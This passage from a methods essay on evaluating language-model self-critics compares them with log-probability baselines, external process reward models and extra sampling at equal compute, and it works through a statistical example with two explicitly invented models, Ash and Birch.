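Phalod also measured how many errors remain when a system answers only the questions it is most confident about. For Phi-2 on ARC-Challenge, LL-SUM did better on this measure, even though self-verification has the higher AUROC. When the system answers 80% of the questions, 32.7% of its answers are wrong with LL-SUM and 38.7% with self-verification. But LL-SUM scored answers it had selected itself, while self-verification scored answers selected by LL-AVG. LL-SUM may have selected better answers, so this comparison mixes solving with critique.

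The study is weak evidence about reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B got only 27.8% of the ARC-Challenge questions right, close to guessing among four options, because it had no chance to reason first. Its self-checks were also only one word long. The need for the baseline still carries over. For a joint critic, an evaluator can average the token log-probabilities in each step and flag as many of the least likely steps as the critic flagged. If the critic's flagged steps contain no more errors than these do, its verdicts add little information, although its written reasons may still be useful.

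Xu and colleagues estimate that an external-critic baseline, in which a separate 7B PRM scores each AIME trace after it is written, takes about four times as much computation as writing the trace with built-in critiques. A self-critic can therefore be worth using even if an external one is somewhat more accurate. But the same computation would let the small model write between five and six traces without any critiques, so both kinds of critic should also be compared with sampling extra traces.

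Xu and colleagues report that AIME traces with the built-in critic average 6,016 reasoning tokens and 2,638 critique tokens, so five attempts with critiques use about as many tokens as seven without. A fair test would compare the answer the critic helps choose from five attempts with a majority vote over seven, but they didn't run this comparison. Across their five problem sets, eight attempts without critiques solved 68.9% of problems at least once and eight with critiques solved 67.6%, so the critiques showed no advantage even before accounting for the extra tokens.

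### Measures for different uses

For choosing answers, the main measure is the accuracy of the chosen answer at equal compute. Verifier gain is a quick estimate of the benefit. Yes-or-no verdicts make choosing harder because many candidates will get the same one. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, found that an ordinary judge model gave both candidates the same score in 27% of comparisons on a set of command-line tasks. They avoided ties by averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. With a finer scale, pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the successful attempt gets the higher score, rose from 73.1% to 77.5%. A joint critic could similarly use the probability of a "1" as its score.

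If the verdicts will serve as rewards in training, both error rates matter, because false acceptances reward bad steps and false rejections penalise good ones. The evaluator should measure both rates repeatedly on new traces as the model changes, using labels that play no part in the reward. Error rates on the common set show whether the critic itself is getting better or worse. The final test is whether the trained model solves more problems than one rewarded only for right answers.

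A human reader needs to know what share of the critic's flags are correct at the error rate of the work they are reading, and how many errors per trace the critic misses. The written reasons for the flags also matter, so people should rate a sample of them. It would be even better to have one group of readers judge answers with the critiques and another without them, then compare how often each group is right.

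### A complete evaluation

Ash and Birch are invented small models that critique their own steps. Each makes ten attempts at ten problems with critiques on and ten more with them off. The common set contains traces by other models on the same problems, with 80 correct and 20 wrong steps per problem. People have labelled all the steps. For both models, critiques make traces 40% longer.

| Problem | Ash right, on | Ash right, off | Birch right, on | Birch right, off | Ash: common errors caught | Birch: common errors caught |
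|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 15 | 16 |
| 2 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 13 | 17 |
| 3 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 7 | 12 | 14 |
| 4 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 11 | 15 |
| 5 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 12 |
| 6 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 13 |
| 7 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| 8 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| 9 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Total | 64 | 62 | 55 | 48 | 90 | 120 |

With critiques on, Ash solves the problem in 64% of attempts and Birch in 55%. Ash's margin of error is 24 points, too wide to be useful, because the problems range from easy to nearly impossible. Comparing the models problem by problem gives a much more precise estimate of the difference. Ash's leads are 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, which average 0.9 attempts out of ten with a standard deviation of 0.57. Dividing by √10 gives a standard error of 0.18, and the 95% multiplier for ten problems is 2.26. Ash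 therefore leads by 9 points, give or take 4.

These totals include unfinished attempts, which count as wrong. The verdicts on the final answers were:

| | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 61 | 3 | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| Birch | 49 | 6 | 12 | 21 | 12 |

With the unfinished attempts left out, Ash would have scored 68% and Birch 62.5%, cutting Ash's lead from 9 points to less than 6.

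The same paired calculation gives a gain from critique of 2 ± 4.5 points for Ash and 7 ± 4.8 points for Birch. Critique seems to help Birch, but its effect on Ash could be zero.

Critiques also have to help Birch more than extra samples would. Suppose a vote succeeds when more than half of the attempts are right, and the success rates in the table are exact. A vote over five attempts with critiques is then right 56% of the time, and a vote over seven without critiques, which uses the same number of tokens, is right 51% of the time. Critique is probably the better use of Birch's tokens, but a single attempt by Ash without critiques uses fewer tokens than either vote and is right 62% of the time.

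**Accuracy of critique.** The step counts are as follows.

| | Correct accepted | Correct rejected | Wrong accepted | Wrong rejected | Balanced F1 | Flag precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash, own traces | 1,748 | 92 | 48 | 112 | 81% | 55% |
| Birch, own traces | 1,530 | 170 | 135 | 165 | 68% | 49% |
| Ash, common set | 744 | 56 | 110 | 90 | 61% | 62% |
| Birch, common set | 720 | 80 | 80 | 120 | 72% | 60% |

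Birch catches 60% of the errors in the common set and Ash catches 45%, a paired difference of 15 ± 4.5 points, and Birch raises only a few more false flags. Ash looks like the better critic when each model critiques its own traces, largely because Ash's mistakes are easier to find. An external critic catches 85% of the errors in Ash's traces but only 65% of those in Birch's.

On the common set, both models' flags identified errors more accurately than their token likelihoods did. Ash flagged 146 steps, of which 90 were errors, compared with 72 errors among the 146 steps to which it assigned the lowest likelihood. Birch flagged 200 steps, of which 120 were errors, compared with 86 among its 200 least likely steps. The external critic was more accurate than either model, with 140 correct flags out of 190.

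Ash with critiques off is the best option tested for choosing answers. If the system can withhold an answer, Birch's verdicts are more selective, and 80% of the answers it accepts are right, compared with 77% for Ash. But Birch accepts only 61 of its 100 attempts, while Ash accepts 79, and ten problems are too few to show that the difference between 80% and 77% is real.

Ash's traces serve a reader better because they contain about one false flag and 0.5 missed errors per attempt, compared with 1.7 and 1.35 for Birch. Birch wrongly rejects 10% of its correct steps, while Ash rejects 5%. Birch also makes more errors than Ash and misses a larger share of them.

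Birch's verdicts look more useful than Ash's for training another model, and the external critic's look more useful still if its cost is acceptable. Both conclusions are tentative until the critics have judged traces from the model to be trained. Using Ash to solve the problems and Birch to check the steps also needs testing, because Birch caught more errors in other models' work but has not yet been tested on Ash's.
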